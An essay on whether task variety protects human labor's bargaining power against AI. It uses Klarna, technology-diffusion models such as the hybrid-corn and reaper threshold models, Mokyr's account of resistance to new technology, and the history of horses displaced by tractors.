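# Task variety and how long human labor keeps its bargaining power against AI

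## What is labor's bargaining power, and why might variety in tasks protect it?

Labor's bargaining power is workers' ability to get better terms from employers, such as higher pay, shorter hours or some say in how the work goes. It depends on what each side stands to lose if they cannot agree. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can do a worker's tasks changes what the employer stands to lose. But AI does not overtake people at every task at once, and a common hope is that this unevenness will keep people needed and so preserve their bargaining power. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that where AI complements human work, "people remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) quotes this line and argues that the hope fails as AI grows more capable.

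In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company and digital bank, launched a customer service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology. The company claims that the chatbot can do the work of 800 full-time agents, according to Fortune (2026). Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount fell by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its revenue grew by 104%. If the remaining employees asked for a raise, how much bargaining power would they have?

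Klarna could afford to pay its employees more, since revenue per employee has reached $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 figure. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has even promised something similar: Tech.co's *Klarna Boss Says He Can Operate on Half of His Staff* quotes him offering employees "less total labor cost, higher cost per individual." But that doesn't mean Klarna has to pay more. It has been shrinking largely by not replacing people who leave, about 20% of the staff each year, so it already counts on resignations. (Three years of that leaves 51% of the original workforce, almost exactly where Klarna ended up, although GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) mentions layoffs too.) An employee's threat to resign has force only if they do something that the chatbot, a colleague, or a new hire couldn't soon pick up.

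### The terms

A *task* is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as answering a refund query. A *job* is a bundle of tasks. For example, Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that a radiologist reads X-rays but also consults with patients, manages staff and keeps up with medical research. Economists began analyzing automation task by task fairly recently; *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits the shift to a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane. This approach matters here because AI can take over most of the tasks in a job and still leave a job, though perhaps a very different one.

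The *labor share* is the percentage of output, or of national income, that goes to workers as pay. An *outside option*, which bargaining theorists also call the disagreement point, is what each side would have if bargaining failed. A worker's might be the next-best job, savings or unemployment benefit, and a firm's is the output it could still get from its AI and replacement workers. *Leverage* is the ability to gain better terms by withholding something the other side needs, as in a strike, or by imposing costs on it, as in a lawsuit or boycott.

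### Four things that come apart

Employment, wages, labor's share of income, and workers' ability to change their terms by refusing to work can move in opposite directions, though discussions of how workers are doing often treat them as the same thing. A hypothetical firm that processes insurance claims illustrates the difference. Its value added is its sales minus what it buys from other companies, including AI services.

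| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 40 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Total pay | $6 million | $3 million |
| Value added | $10 million | $15 million |
| Labor share | 60% | 20% |

Everyone who kept a job got a 25% raise, and labor's share of the firm's income fell by two-thirds. The American economy has lately shown, in a much milder form, that pay can rise while labor's share falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay after inflation was 0.7% higher than a year before, while output per hour was 2.4% higher. The labor share was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) recounts that the share held between roughly 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. The decline therefore began well before today's AI systems, and it would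 be a mistake to attribute it to them. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" so far.

Labor's share can fall without workers getting poorer. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* emphasizes that automation also makes output cheaper. A given wage may therefore buy more, and the forty people at the claims firm could be living better than before.

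What the table lacks is any row for leverage, and nobody could work one out from the numbers in it. Say that the forty handle disputed claims, and that no claim gets paid without them. If the firm could hire and train replacements within a week at the same $75,000, a walkout would cost it about a week of value added, or $290,000. If the work takes a license and a year of training, and the forty walk out together, the cost could approach $15 million. The headcount, the wage and the labor share are identical in both versions, and yet the licensed group can ask for a great deal more. (The replaceable group may be perfectly comfortable, if other firms also pay $75,000. A good outside option of their own protects them from a pay cut. It doesn't get them a raise.)

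Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that computers seemed likely to eliminate. Over four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, and inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Their explanation is that software took over the accounting clerks' simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people could do the job. For inventory clerks, it took over the tracking and price calculations that had required training and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, they found that wages rose by 18% when the expertise an occupation required went up by one standard deviation. Wages are an imperfect measure of bargaining power, but the inventory clerks' case suggests that workers can lose it even as employers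 hire more of them.

Some economists would say that this puts too much weight on technology. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, distinguish two pictures of the labor market. In the competitive picture, supply and demand set the wage and neither employers nor workers have power over it, so pay changes only when supply or demand does, and new technology is the obvious explanation. In the other, employers have power to set wages, so pay depends heavily on unions, minimum wages and the unemployment rate. They favor the second picture and blame policy for most of the weak wage growth in the United States since 1979. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth jumped, yet wages grew broadly because unemployment was low.

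This account is plausible for past technologies. It is less reassuring about AI, because its distinction between technology and power blurs once the technology can replace the worker, which directly improves the employer's outside option. In the model in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023), the threat of automation weakens workers in wage bargaining even if firms never carry it out.

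### The protective argument

The case for thinking that variety among tasks will protect labor is a chain of four claims:

1. Tasks differ, so AI displaces people unevenly.
2. Uneven displacement leaves people needed.
3. Being needed gives people leverage.
4. Leverage sustains people's wider influence, and makes it affordable to keep them overseeing AI.

Any of these could be true while the next one is false. Brynjolfsson's sentence joins the second and third with an "and", but the example of the inventory clerks is a reason to keep them separate.

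Tasks differ for at least three reasons, which probably won't last equally long. The most familiar is that AI can do some tasks better than others. Until recently, programmers had to spell out every step of a task for a computer, so people kept the tasks they could do without being able to explain how, such as recognizing a friend in a baby photograph. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, named for his 1966 observation that we know more than we can tell. Autor and Thompson argue that modern AI has overcome the paradox because it learns from examples and doesn't need the rules. This kind of variety shrinks whenever AI improves at the tasks it does worst.

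Another reason is the cost of deploying AI in a given setting. Suppose fitting an AI system to a company's records, testing it and getting it approved costs $500,000. An insurer with fifty people on the task might recover that within a year, but a three-person office never would, even though the AI is equally capable in both places. Cost can also lead a firm to automate only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to convert an AI model's accuracy into the labor it saves. The idea is that a person has to resolve whatever uncertainty the model leaves, and a firm will stop paying for accuracy once the next improvement costs more than the labor it would save. This mix of human and AI work may not last. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a machine briefly beat either alone, until the machines improved and the human partner had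 nothing to add.

Buyers may also prefer a person for some tasks. A patient, for example, may want a doctor to deliver the diagnosis even when a machine has made it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects such preferences to last. In a 2025 blog post that Mohseni cites, he argued that humans will keep an edge over AI because they care about one another. Klarna may be an example, since it went back to human customer service after its first big push into AI. But customers may have wanted a person, or the chatbot may just not have been good enough yet, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The difference matters because a better chatbot would fix only the second problem.

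*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) builds a related distinction into a model of labor demand. It classifies the tasks in an occupation as execution or evaluation, and separately by whether AI can do them. AI may be capable of a task that still requires a human verdict, and it may be unable to do a pure execution task that involves physical action. Two occupations in which AI can do the same share of tasks may therefore fare differently. In the paper's example, a 10% fall in the demand for human execution cuts total human labor by 7.5% in one occupation and by 5.7% in another, only because execution makes up less of the human work in the second. The model also assumes that some fraction of evaluation remains human however capable AI becomes. Much of the argument for protection depends on whether that is true and how large the fraction is.

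The claim that displacement will be uneven would fail if AI became good at its weakest tasks soon after its strongest ones, and cheap enough to deploy nearly everywhere. The only remaining difference between tasks would then be the demand for a human to do them.

**Uneven displacement leaves people needed.** This claim can fail even if AI never learns the remaining tasks, because a firm can sometimes do without them. A company whose AI cannot handle telephone calls may stop taking them. The remaining tasks may also require very few people, as when one person signs off on work that once occupied a thousand. The claim is stronger if new tasks keep appearing, as they have so far. According to Autor and Thompson, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They add that new expertise typically benefits different people from those whose expertise has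 just lost its value, and that it may not arrive fast enough to make up the losses.

Being needed gives people leverage if the buyer cannot go elsewhere. When many people can supply the same thing, they bid against one another, and each ends up with little more than they would get without a deal. In Mohseni's bargaining model, this holds however much the buyer depends on the thing supplied. Leverage comes from a *chokepoint*, a needed input that one supplier controls, or that several control by acting together. The forty licensed claims handlers have one, but a large number of people doing indispensable work separately may not.

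Bargaining power sustains workers' political influence and their oversight of AI. Autor and Thompson think that democratic legitimacy depends partly on citizens being seen to contribute to the economy as well as benefit from it, and they fear that a democracy in which most people look like claimants "might not survive for long as a democracy." They add that a steep fall in labor's share of income could bring on this crisis even while plenty of human work remained. As for oversight, as long as a firm needs skilled people for the work itself, those people can also check what the AI does at little extra cost. Once the firm no longer needs them for that work, every checker is an added expense.

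Workers could have leverage without it doing either of these things. A small group might hold all of it and use it to raise its own pay. People might also stay in their roles without really checking anything. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* reports a finding that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a slower version, in which people's capacity to penalize AI systems depends on how independent of AI they remain. As AI failures become rarer relative to the burden of staying independent, people rely on AI more and their capacity to penalize it shrinks. The model's mechanism is natural selection among humans, which would take generations, but habit could presumably have the same effect much faster.

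Pay is therefore only part of what depends on the chain. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thought, and that automation removes this reason. If they are right, people have roughly as long as their real leverage lasts to secure their influence by some other means.

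## Why do better technologies spread slowly when their uses differ?

A better technology almost never takes over everywhere at once, even when nobody organizes against it. The share of possible users who have adopted it usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the end. Economists call this spread *diffusion*. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* surveys the two leading explanations of the curve. In the epidemic model, people adopt late because they hear about the technology late. In the probit model, also called the threshold model, they adopt late because the technology isn't yet worth its cost to them. Variety among tasks causes delay mainly in the threshold model, so it matters which model is more accurate.

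### Hybrid corn and the spread of news

American farmers began planting hybrid corn commercially in the early 1930s. It yielded about 15 to 20% more than the corn it replaced and required no expensive machine, yet farmers did not all switch within a season or two. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and district. He summarized each curve by when it began, how steep it was, and the level at which it flattened out.

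The date hybrid corn took hold, the speed at which it spread and the share of land it eventually covered all varied a great deal by region. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach 10% until after 1948. On his scale of adoption speed, a score of 1 meant going from 12% to 88% in four years, and a score of 0.5 meant taking eight. Hybrids spread fastest in and around Iowa. By 1959 they covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas they had leveled off at 30 to 60%.

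Griliches explained these differences by profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places that grew the most corn. Southern farmers were late largely because good hybrids for the South hardly existed until the mid-1940s. Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. A 20% increase adds 10 bushels an acre to a yield of 50, but only 4 to a yield of 20. On the dry western fringe, hybrids were profitable only on irrigated or unusually good land, so many farmers never planted them on the rest of their land.

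This leaves a puzzle about the farmer in Iowa who could buy good seed in 1936 and didn't. Griliches noted that farmers doubted the new corn and tried it on a small part of their land first. A few years later Edwin Mansfield, who studied industrial machinery, turned this sort of hesitation into a formal model, which David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out. If people learn of an innovation by running into someone who already uses it, the number of new adopters depends on how often users and non-users meet. With *P* as the share who have adopted and *n* as a constant for how readily contact leads to adoption:

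dP/dt = n × P × (1 − P)

Among 1,000 farmers with *n* set to 1, about ten a year adopt when only ten have already done so, because there are few people to learn from. The rate rises to 250 a year at 500 adopters, then falls back to about ten at 990, because few farmers are left to adopt. The equation's solution is the logistic curve that Griliches had fitted.

Mansfield's data covered twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. The time until half the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8, according to Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2018). Firms adopted faster when the innovation was more profitable and when it cost less relative to their assets.

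If ignorance were the only obstacle to adopting a better technology, every employer would gain by adopting it from the first day, so the delay would give workers little protection, lasting only until the news spread. Few employers can still be unaware of AI, but they may well lack evidence that it works for businesses like theirs. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) models this as social learning, in which skeptics watch how earlier adopters fare and switch once the results outweigh their doubts. This delay can be long when the early results are mixed, but a technology that really is better reduces these doubts as it spreads, provided that enough optimists try it to start the process.

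### The reaper and the size of the farm

Paul David thought that people could know all about an innovation and still be right to refuse it. His example, in a 1966 study, was the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Two rival inventors patented versions in 1833 and 1834, but farmers didn't buy many until the mid-1850s, according to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016).

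A reaper cost the same whether its owner had ten acres of wheat or a hundred, while the harvest wages it saved rose with every acre. There was therefore a break-even size:

break-even acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ wages saved per acre

An *adoption threshold* is the cost or quality at which a technology becomes worth using for a particular user or task. In an example with invented numbers, a reaper that costs $23 a year and saves 50 cents an acre pays on 46 acres or more. If higher harvest wages raise the saving to 75 cents, the threshold falls to 31 acres. David's actual estimate of the threshold for the early 1850s was also 46 acres. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an undated paper on the reaper's spread in and around Virginia, reports that this was 21 acres more than the average farm had in wheat, and that the gap shrank to 5 acres over the next four years. Farms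 were growing, and railroad building was lowering the threshold by pushing up the price of labor, so more and more farmers found that a reaper paid, without having to learn anything new. David called this a "moving equilibrium" because at each moment both the farmers who bought reapers and those who didn't were making the right choice.

Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, examined the same twenty-year delay and doubted this answer. Company records showed that farmers had bought jointly in about a quarter of the 1850s reaper purchases he sampled. Some farmers hired a reaper, at 50 to 75 cents an acre. David's calculation also ignored the enormous improvements in the reaper since the 1830s. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers.

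I think the objection is right about farms, but it weakens the general idea of a threshold less. Neighbors who shared a machine could reach the break-even acreage together, and better machines lowered that acreage. The objection does show that a fixed cost protects small operations only until somebody finds a way to spread it. A three-person office that could never justify a $500,000 AI system might pay $5,000 if a hundred offices are similar enough to share one.

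We can't tell which account is right from the shape of the curve. David shows that if thresholds follow a bell-like distribution called the log-logistic and the break-even point falls by a constant percentage each year, the threshold model produces the same logistic curve as contagion. Young finds that some mechanisms leave distinctive patterns in how adoption speeds up. Under contagion, for example, the percentage growth in the number of adopters must fall from the start. But he points out that a threshold model driven by outside changes can reproduce any rising curve, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how the thresholds are distributed and how fast costs are falling.

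### How much time does variety buy?

Those two quantities are enough for a rough estimate. Let "cost" mean the cost of getting a task done by AI to an acceptable standard, so that better quality at the same price counts as a fall in cost. Each task needs some improvement before AI is worth using. For one task it might be a halving of cost, and for another a factor of a thousand. Because the factors range so widely, it is easier to work with their natural logarithms. Assume that:

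- the log of the improvement needed is normally distributed across tasks, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*;
- cost falls at a steady log rate *g*, so that after *t* years the log of the improvement achieved is *gt*.

AI is then worth using for every task whose requirement is below *gt*. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of such tasks is:

share adopted = Φ((gt − m) / s)

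A normal distribution has 10% of its mass below the point 1.28 standard deviations under the mean, and 90% below the point 1.28 above it. So adoption reaches 10% when *gt* = *m* − 1.28*s*, and 90% when *gt* = *m* + 1.28*s*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

**time from 10% to 90% ≈ 2.56 × s / g**

The average difficulty of the tasks affects when the change starts, but not how long it takes.

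If *s* is ln 10, or about 2.3, a task one standard deviation above the mean needs ten times as much improvement as the average task, and the task at the 90th percentile needs about 370 times as much as the one at the 10th. The following table shows how long this variety lasts.

| Yearly fall in cost | g | From 10% to 90% of tasks | From 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 56 years | 23 years |
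| Half | 0.69 | 8.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.3 | 2.6 years | 1 year |

The tasks are the same in every row, but how long their variety delays AI depends on how fast AI improves. In the top row, a worker whose task is near the middle of the range could retire before AI got much further. In the bottom row, an apprentice might not finish training before it did. For variety alone to stretch the bottom row to 56 years, the 90th-percentile task would have to need 10^56 times as much improvement as the 10th-percentile task, which is hard to imagine.

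A similar calculation applies to places. David observes that a single adoption curve for the whole United States would have covered a much longer period than the curves for individual states, because Alabama was only beginning when Iowa had nearly finished. AI could therefore spread through one occupation in a couple of years while taking much longer to spread through the whole economy, and the slower overall pace would do little to help people in that occupation.

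### Where the simple model goes wrong

A bell curve has thin tails, and the real distribution may not. Suppose that a tenth of tasks need a further millionfold improvement on top of everything in the model. At 10% a year this holds them back for another 131 years. At tenfold a year it is six. Some tasks may have no threshold at all, because the buyer wants a person and no price will change that. Adoption then flattens out below 100%, as it did in western Kansas. (Griliches warned that such ceilings can move. Better hybrids would raise them, and so would a better market for corn.)

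The assumption of a single rate *g* is probably the most misleading one, because using a new technology involves several costs that may not fall at the same rate. Even hybrid corn, which looked simple, involved many of them. David explains that the plants needed more nutrients to reach their full yield, so farmers had to buy fertilizer and tanks to hold it, find more water, and control the weeds that also thrived on the fertilizer. Farmers also needed enough credit to survive a bad harvest, since they would have to buy seed again the next year. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996), the economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that the more the parts of a system depend on one another, the harder it is to change any of them.

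Suppose an AI system costs $100 per unit of work, of which $90 is computing and $10 is everything else, such as equipment, regulatory approval and reorganization. If computing gets ten times cheaper every year and the rest gets only 10% cheaper, the total falls to $18 after one year, $9.00 after two, $7.38 after three and $6.57 after four. The yearly fall shrinks from 82% to 11%, even though computing is still getting ten times cheaper every year, because almost all of the remaining cost is for other things. Tasks that needed only a modest improvement are therefore automated quickly, while those that needed a large one are automated later, as the other costs slowly fall.

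I think this is the best reason to expect variety to protect some workers for longer than the price of AI would suggest. But it depends on the slow-falling costs continuing to fall slowly. If AI also becomes good at integrating itself with a company's records or drafting its safety case, the $10 cost will start to fall faster too. Laying cable and replacing machinery may take longer to speed up.

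New tasks also complicate the model because they add to the work that AI can't yet take over. *New Frontiers*, by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, reports that 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties unknown in 1940, which corresponds very roughly to a stock of tasks that grows by 1.2% a year. Suppose that when a new task appears, the cost of using AI on it must fall a thousandfold before AI is worth using. If costs fall by 10% a year, people keep a new task for about 66 years, and in the long run a little over half of all tasks are still too new to automate. If costs fall tenfold a year, people keep it for three years, and the share is 3.5%. New tasks would have to appear about 22 times as fast to bring the share back to a little over half. They might appear somewhat faster, because cheap AI makes new things possible, but AI may also be able to do many of them from the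 day they appear.

Firms may also hold off after a technology has passed break-even because a better or cheaper version is coming. Under a rule David gives from work with Trond Olsen, a firm compares a year's benefit from the machine with what it would save by waiting a year to buy, which is the interest on the price plus the expected drop in the price. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and saves $20,000 a year, with interest at 5%. If the price is steady, waiting a year saves $5,000 in interest but loses the $20,000 the machine would have saved, so the firm should buy. If the price is about to fall by 30%, waiting saves $35,000, so the firm should wait.

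Very fast progress makes buyers choosier, but it doesn't delay them for long. When prices fall tenfold a year, a firm following the rule waits until the machine would pay for itself in about five months. Prices soon fall that far. For a machine that never wears out, again with interest at 5%, waiting delays adoption by about 11 years when prices fall by 10% a year and by under two years when they fall tenfold. If all firms face the same interest rate and expect the same price cuts, the delay is the same for each, so the S-curve starts later but is no flatter. A firm that rents AI by the month has no large purchase to postpone, though it may still put off retraining its staff. In Stokey's version of the model, the cost of learning falls as neighbors adopt, so even a farmer who needs no machine has a reason to let others go first.

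Wages are also part of the threshold. In Stokey's model, a labor-saving machine is worth buying only where labor is expensive enough, which is one reason poor countries adopt such machines late. Workers can therefore keep a task longer by accepting lower pay. This protects their jobs but tends to weaken their bargaining power, because employers need them only at the lower wage and would buy the machine if that wage rose.

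### When people refuse

In the explanations so far, adoption is slow because people sensibly wait when a new technology is unproven, not yet worth it for them, or about to get cheaper, and nobody tries to block it. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997) examines profitable technologies that fail to spread because the people who stand to lose from them take the decision out of the market.

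People who lose from a new technology have good reason to resist it outside the market, where they can vote for a technology by buying it but can't stop others from buying it. Mokyr describes a society's actual rule for accepting technologies as a weighted mixture of the market, a popular vote, and decisions by some authorized body, which might be a parliament, a court, a panel of experts or even a violent mob. Much of the conflict is over how much weight each one gets. In principle, the winners could compensate the losers and everyone would come out ahead. Mokyr thinks this rarely happens directly, because it is so hard to identify the losers and measure their losses.

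Owners of obsolete machines seldom resist new technology. When steam engines made good watermill sites less valuable in Lancashire, the mill owners took the loss and bought steam engines. Skilled workers can't switch as easily, because skills take years to acquire, the ability to learn declines with age, and a worker can't sell an old skill to pay for training in a new one. Mokyr accordingly finds much of the resistance among people with skills to protect. Europe's craft guilds, many of which began as training and insurance associations, came to regulate prices, production methods and entry to the trade, which left innovators very little room. As late as 1855, the cabinetmakers' guild in Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way to make furniture from bent wood, because he wasn't a registered cabinetmaker. The court got around the guild by declaring his workshop an "Imperial privileged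 factory".

In terms of the formula, resistance is a barrier that better engineering doesn't lower. A licensing rule can hold for decades and then disappear in a single vote, while the technology keeps improving. If costs fall tenfold a year, they will have fallen 100,000-fold by the time a rule that lasts five years is repealed. Most of the tasks it covered will have passed their thresholds long before then, so AI could take them all over at about the same time. Mokyr, writing about technology in general, expects change to come in bursts for much the same reason. The rule does delay automation, but the workers it protects may get less warning than they would have had without it.

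In the protective argument, people have leverage because the economy needs them. Resistance also reverses this, because a guild, a union or a licensed profession uses the leverage it already has to keep the economy dependent on its members. The longer it waits, the less leverage it may have. The result is not necessarily bad for everyone else. Mokyr allows that resistance can be a source of stability, and that resisters sometimes want a different new technology rather than none. After 1945, Swedish and German unions joined coalitions to raise productivity, which he attributes to their having so many members that the gains came back to them.

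The main limit on this kind of power is competition from places it doesn't reach. Bombay's cotton unions fought hard against new methods in the 1920s and 1930s, and the city lost much of its market to other areas. Mokyr, following the historian Morris D. Morris, blames the loss on the unions' militancy.

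## How long did horses last against the tractor?

Horses worked on American farms for half a century after gasoline tractors went on sale in 1902, even though they had no guild to protect them. Tractors did not outnumber them until 1954. Horses lasted partly because early tractors could do only some of a farm's work. But they were less secure than their numbers suggested. By the mid-1920s, breeders were raising far too few colts to replace them.

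### The decline in numbers

According to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026), the American horse population grew sixfold while railroads and steam engines spread, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. That count covers towns as well as farms, and apparently mules as well as horses. The number of animals in towns declined first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

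The decline took much longer on farms. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) counted farm horses and mules separately, and the table gives its figures in millions.

| Year | Farm horses and mules, all ages | Aged three or over | Colts under one year | Tractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 | 20.2 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 1925 | 22.6 | 20.1 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 17.3 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
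| 1950 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| 1952 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 4.2 |

By 1960 about 3 million horses and mules remained. Southeast AgNet's *From Horsepower to Tractor Power* dates when tractors first outnumbered them to the 1954 farm census, which counted 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules. But a tractor did the work of several animals (USDA estimated that each one on farms in 1952 had displaced about 3.5), so comparing numbers makes the change look later than it was. Measured by pulling power, tractors overtook animals in the 1930s. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on farms in 1920, 40% in 1930, 65% in 1940 and 88% in 1950.

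### What early tractors could not do

The first gasoline tractors weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and suited few farms. In 1917 Ford brought out the Fordson, a much smaller model that it could mass-produce, and by 1922 its price had fallen to $395. The Fordson plowed well and could pull machines for mowing hay and cutting grain. According to White, who wrote a history of the American tractor, plowing took about 60% of the power a wheat farm used in a year, and farmers often kept one or two extra horses for it. A tractor that could only plow replaced those extra horses but not the others.

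The remaining horses still had plenty of work. Corn and cotton grow in rows, and farmers had to drive a cultivator between the rows to kill weeds while the crop was standing. The Fordson was too low to pass over the plants without crushing them. When an older technology survives in the uses where it still has an advantage, its survival is called a *retreat*, and row crops were a very large one for the horse. Manufacturers then removed the horse's advantages one by one.

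| Work that favored horses | The tractor's problem | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating corn and cotton | Too low to clear the growing plants | International Harvester's high-clearance Farmall, 1925 |
| Towing harvesting machines | The machine drew its power from a wheel rolling along the ground | The power take-off, a shaft that runs the machine from the tractor's engine, after 1922 |
| Hauling | Steel wheels were slow and shook the tractor | Rubber tires, 1932 |
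| All work on one-mule farms | Too large and expensive | A small general-purpose tractor, 1934 |

Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer required horses by the early 1940s. Until then, farmers who bought a tractor seldom sold the whole team. In 1940 about 23% of farms had a tractor, and four-fifths of those also kept horses or mules. By 1954, 58% of farms had a tractor, and only about a third of those still had horses or mules. Tractors and horses complemented each other in 1940, but only until engineers had dealt with the tasks that tractors did badly.

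### Scale and scope

*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2016) distinguishes two ways a technology spreads. Its scale grows when more of its potential users adopt it. Its scope, the range of tasks it can do, grows when someone redesigns it for new uses. Most research on diffusion, including the threshold model, concentrates on scale. Gross argues that scope explains why the Corn Belt adopted tractors late, because no price cut could have made a Fordson useful for cultivating corn.

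To test this, Gross used data on 1,059 counties in twelve Midwestern states. If the tractor's limited scope was the obstacle to adoption, wheat counties should have taken up tractors first, and corn counties should have caught up once the Farmall and its imitators arrived. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of farmland in wheat, so a county with 30% of its land in wheat gained about 12 points more than a county with none. The share of land in corn made no difference in those years. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and the corn counties nearly caught up.

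The result holds when Gross controls for differences between corn and wheat counties in farm size, debt and federal aid during the Depression. The need for tractors to pull the new mechanical corn harvesters is also unlikely to explain it, because only about 10% of Iowa farms had a harvester in 1940, while 55% had a tractor. The most direct evidence is that in 1940, tractor-owning farms in wheat counties were much more likely than those in corn counties to have a model from before 1930, and much less likely to have one from after 1935.

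Corn farming thus kept horses in use for roughly another decade. How long this lasted depended partly on luck, since International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project that produced the Farmall, and only the company's president saved it. Gross estimates that if corn counties had adopted tractors as quickly as wheat counties, the Midwest would have had about 25% more farms with tractors in 1930, saving labor equal to about 10% of the region's hired farm labor.

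Gross also models why the general-purpose design came late. Manufacturers first develop a machine for the uses that promise the most profit for the least research. They tend to invest too little in making it more general, because the companies that make its attachments get some of the benefit. On this account, some tasks were left to horses because manufacturers gave them lower priority, not necessarily because they were the hardest, and the more horses remained, the larger the market for a machine that could replace them. One engineer pointed out in 1922 that 94% of farms in six corn states still relied on horses, and recommended a tractor that could cultivate as well as plow.

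This complicates the previous section's calculation, in which steadily falling costs make it economical to automate tasks one after another. A redesign can make a whole class of tasks automatable at once. The Fordson's falling price gave corn farmers little warning of this.

### Better tractors and higher wages

Historians have often blamed poor credit or small farms for the tractor's slow spread. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, ask whether it was slow at all, given what tractors could do and what labor cost. In their model nothing obstructs adoption. Farmers can rent whatever they need, and each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land. Pulling power comes from tractor work and horse work, and both of these also require labor. The estimates imply that farmers chose between them roughly as follows:

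tractor work ÷ horse work = constant × (cost of horse work ÷ cost of tractor work)^5.46

With an exponent that large, a 10% rise in the relative cost of horse work increases the ratio by 68%.

Higher wages raised the cost of farming with horses more than the cost of farming with tractors, because horses required more labor. Horses need care every day, even when they aren't working. Olmstead and Rhode cite a USDA estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year on looking after animals. Manuelli and Seshadri also find that it was harder to economize on labor when working with horses than with tractors. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractor numbers also rose rapidly.

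Tractors were also improving. An index of their quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while their average price rose only modestly. The model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages stay at their 1910 level, and far too few if quality does. When both change, its predictions closely match the actual number of tractors, without assuming that farmers were ignorant, short of credit or attached to their animals.

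The model is less accurate for horses, predicting a faster decline after 1940 than actually occurred. Farmers' attachment to their animals may partly explain the gap. Many kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Gross objects that a single national index of quality overlooks how much a tractor's usefulness varied from place to place. Gross's explanation is compatible with the model's, since scope accounts for the order in which regions switched to tractors, while wages and quality account for much of the national pace.

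Manuelli and Seshadri find that farmers would have bought nearly the same number of tractors if horse prices had stayed at their 1910 level, so cheaper horses seem to have done little to slow the change. The price of a horse was a small part of the cost of working it. Wages may likewise be a small part of the cost of employing some workers, because the employer also pays for supervision, office space and insurance. Even a large pay cut would leave those costs in place.

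By the model's estimates, the price of a tractor of constant quality fell by about a third from 1920 to 1955, or roughly 1% a year. The thirty or forty years that horses lasted against the tractor are therefore a poor guide to how long human labor will last against a technology that gets cheaper much faster.

### A large herd with few colts

From 1918 to 1925, the number of farm animals old enough to work hardly changed, going from 20.2 million to 20.1 million after a small peak in 1923. Over the same period, the number of colts fell by more than 60%. Anyone who judged the horse's prospects only by the number at work would have missed this decline.

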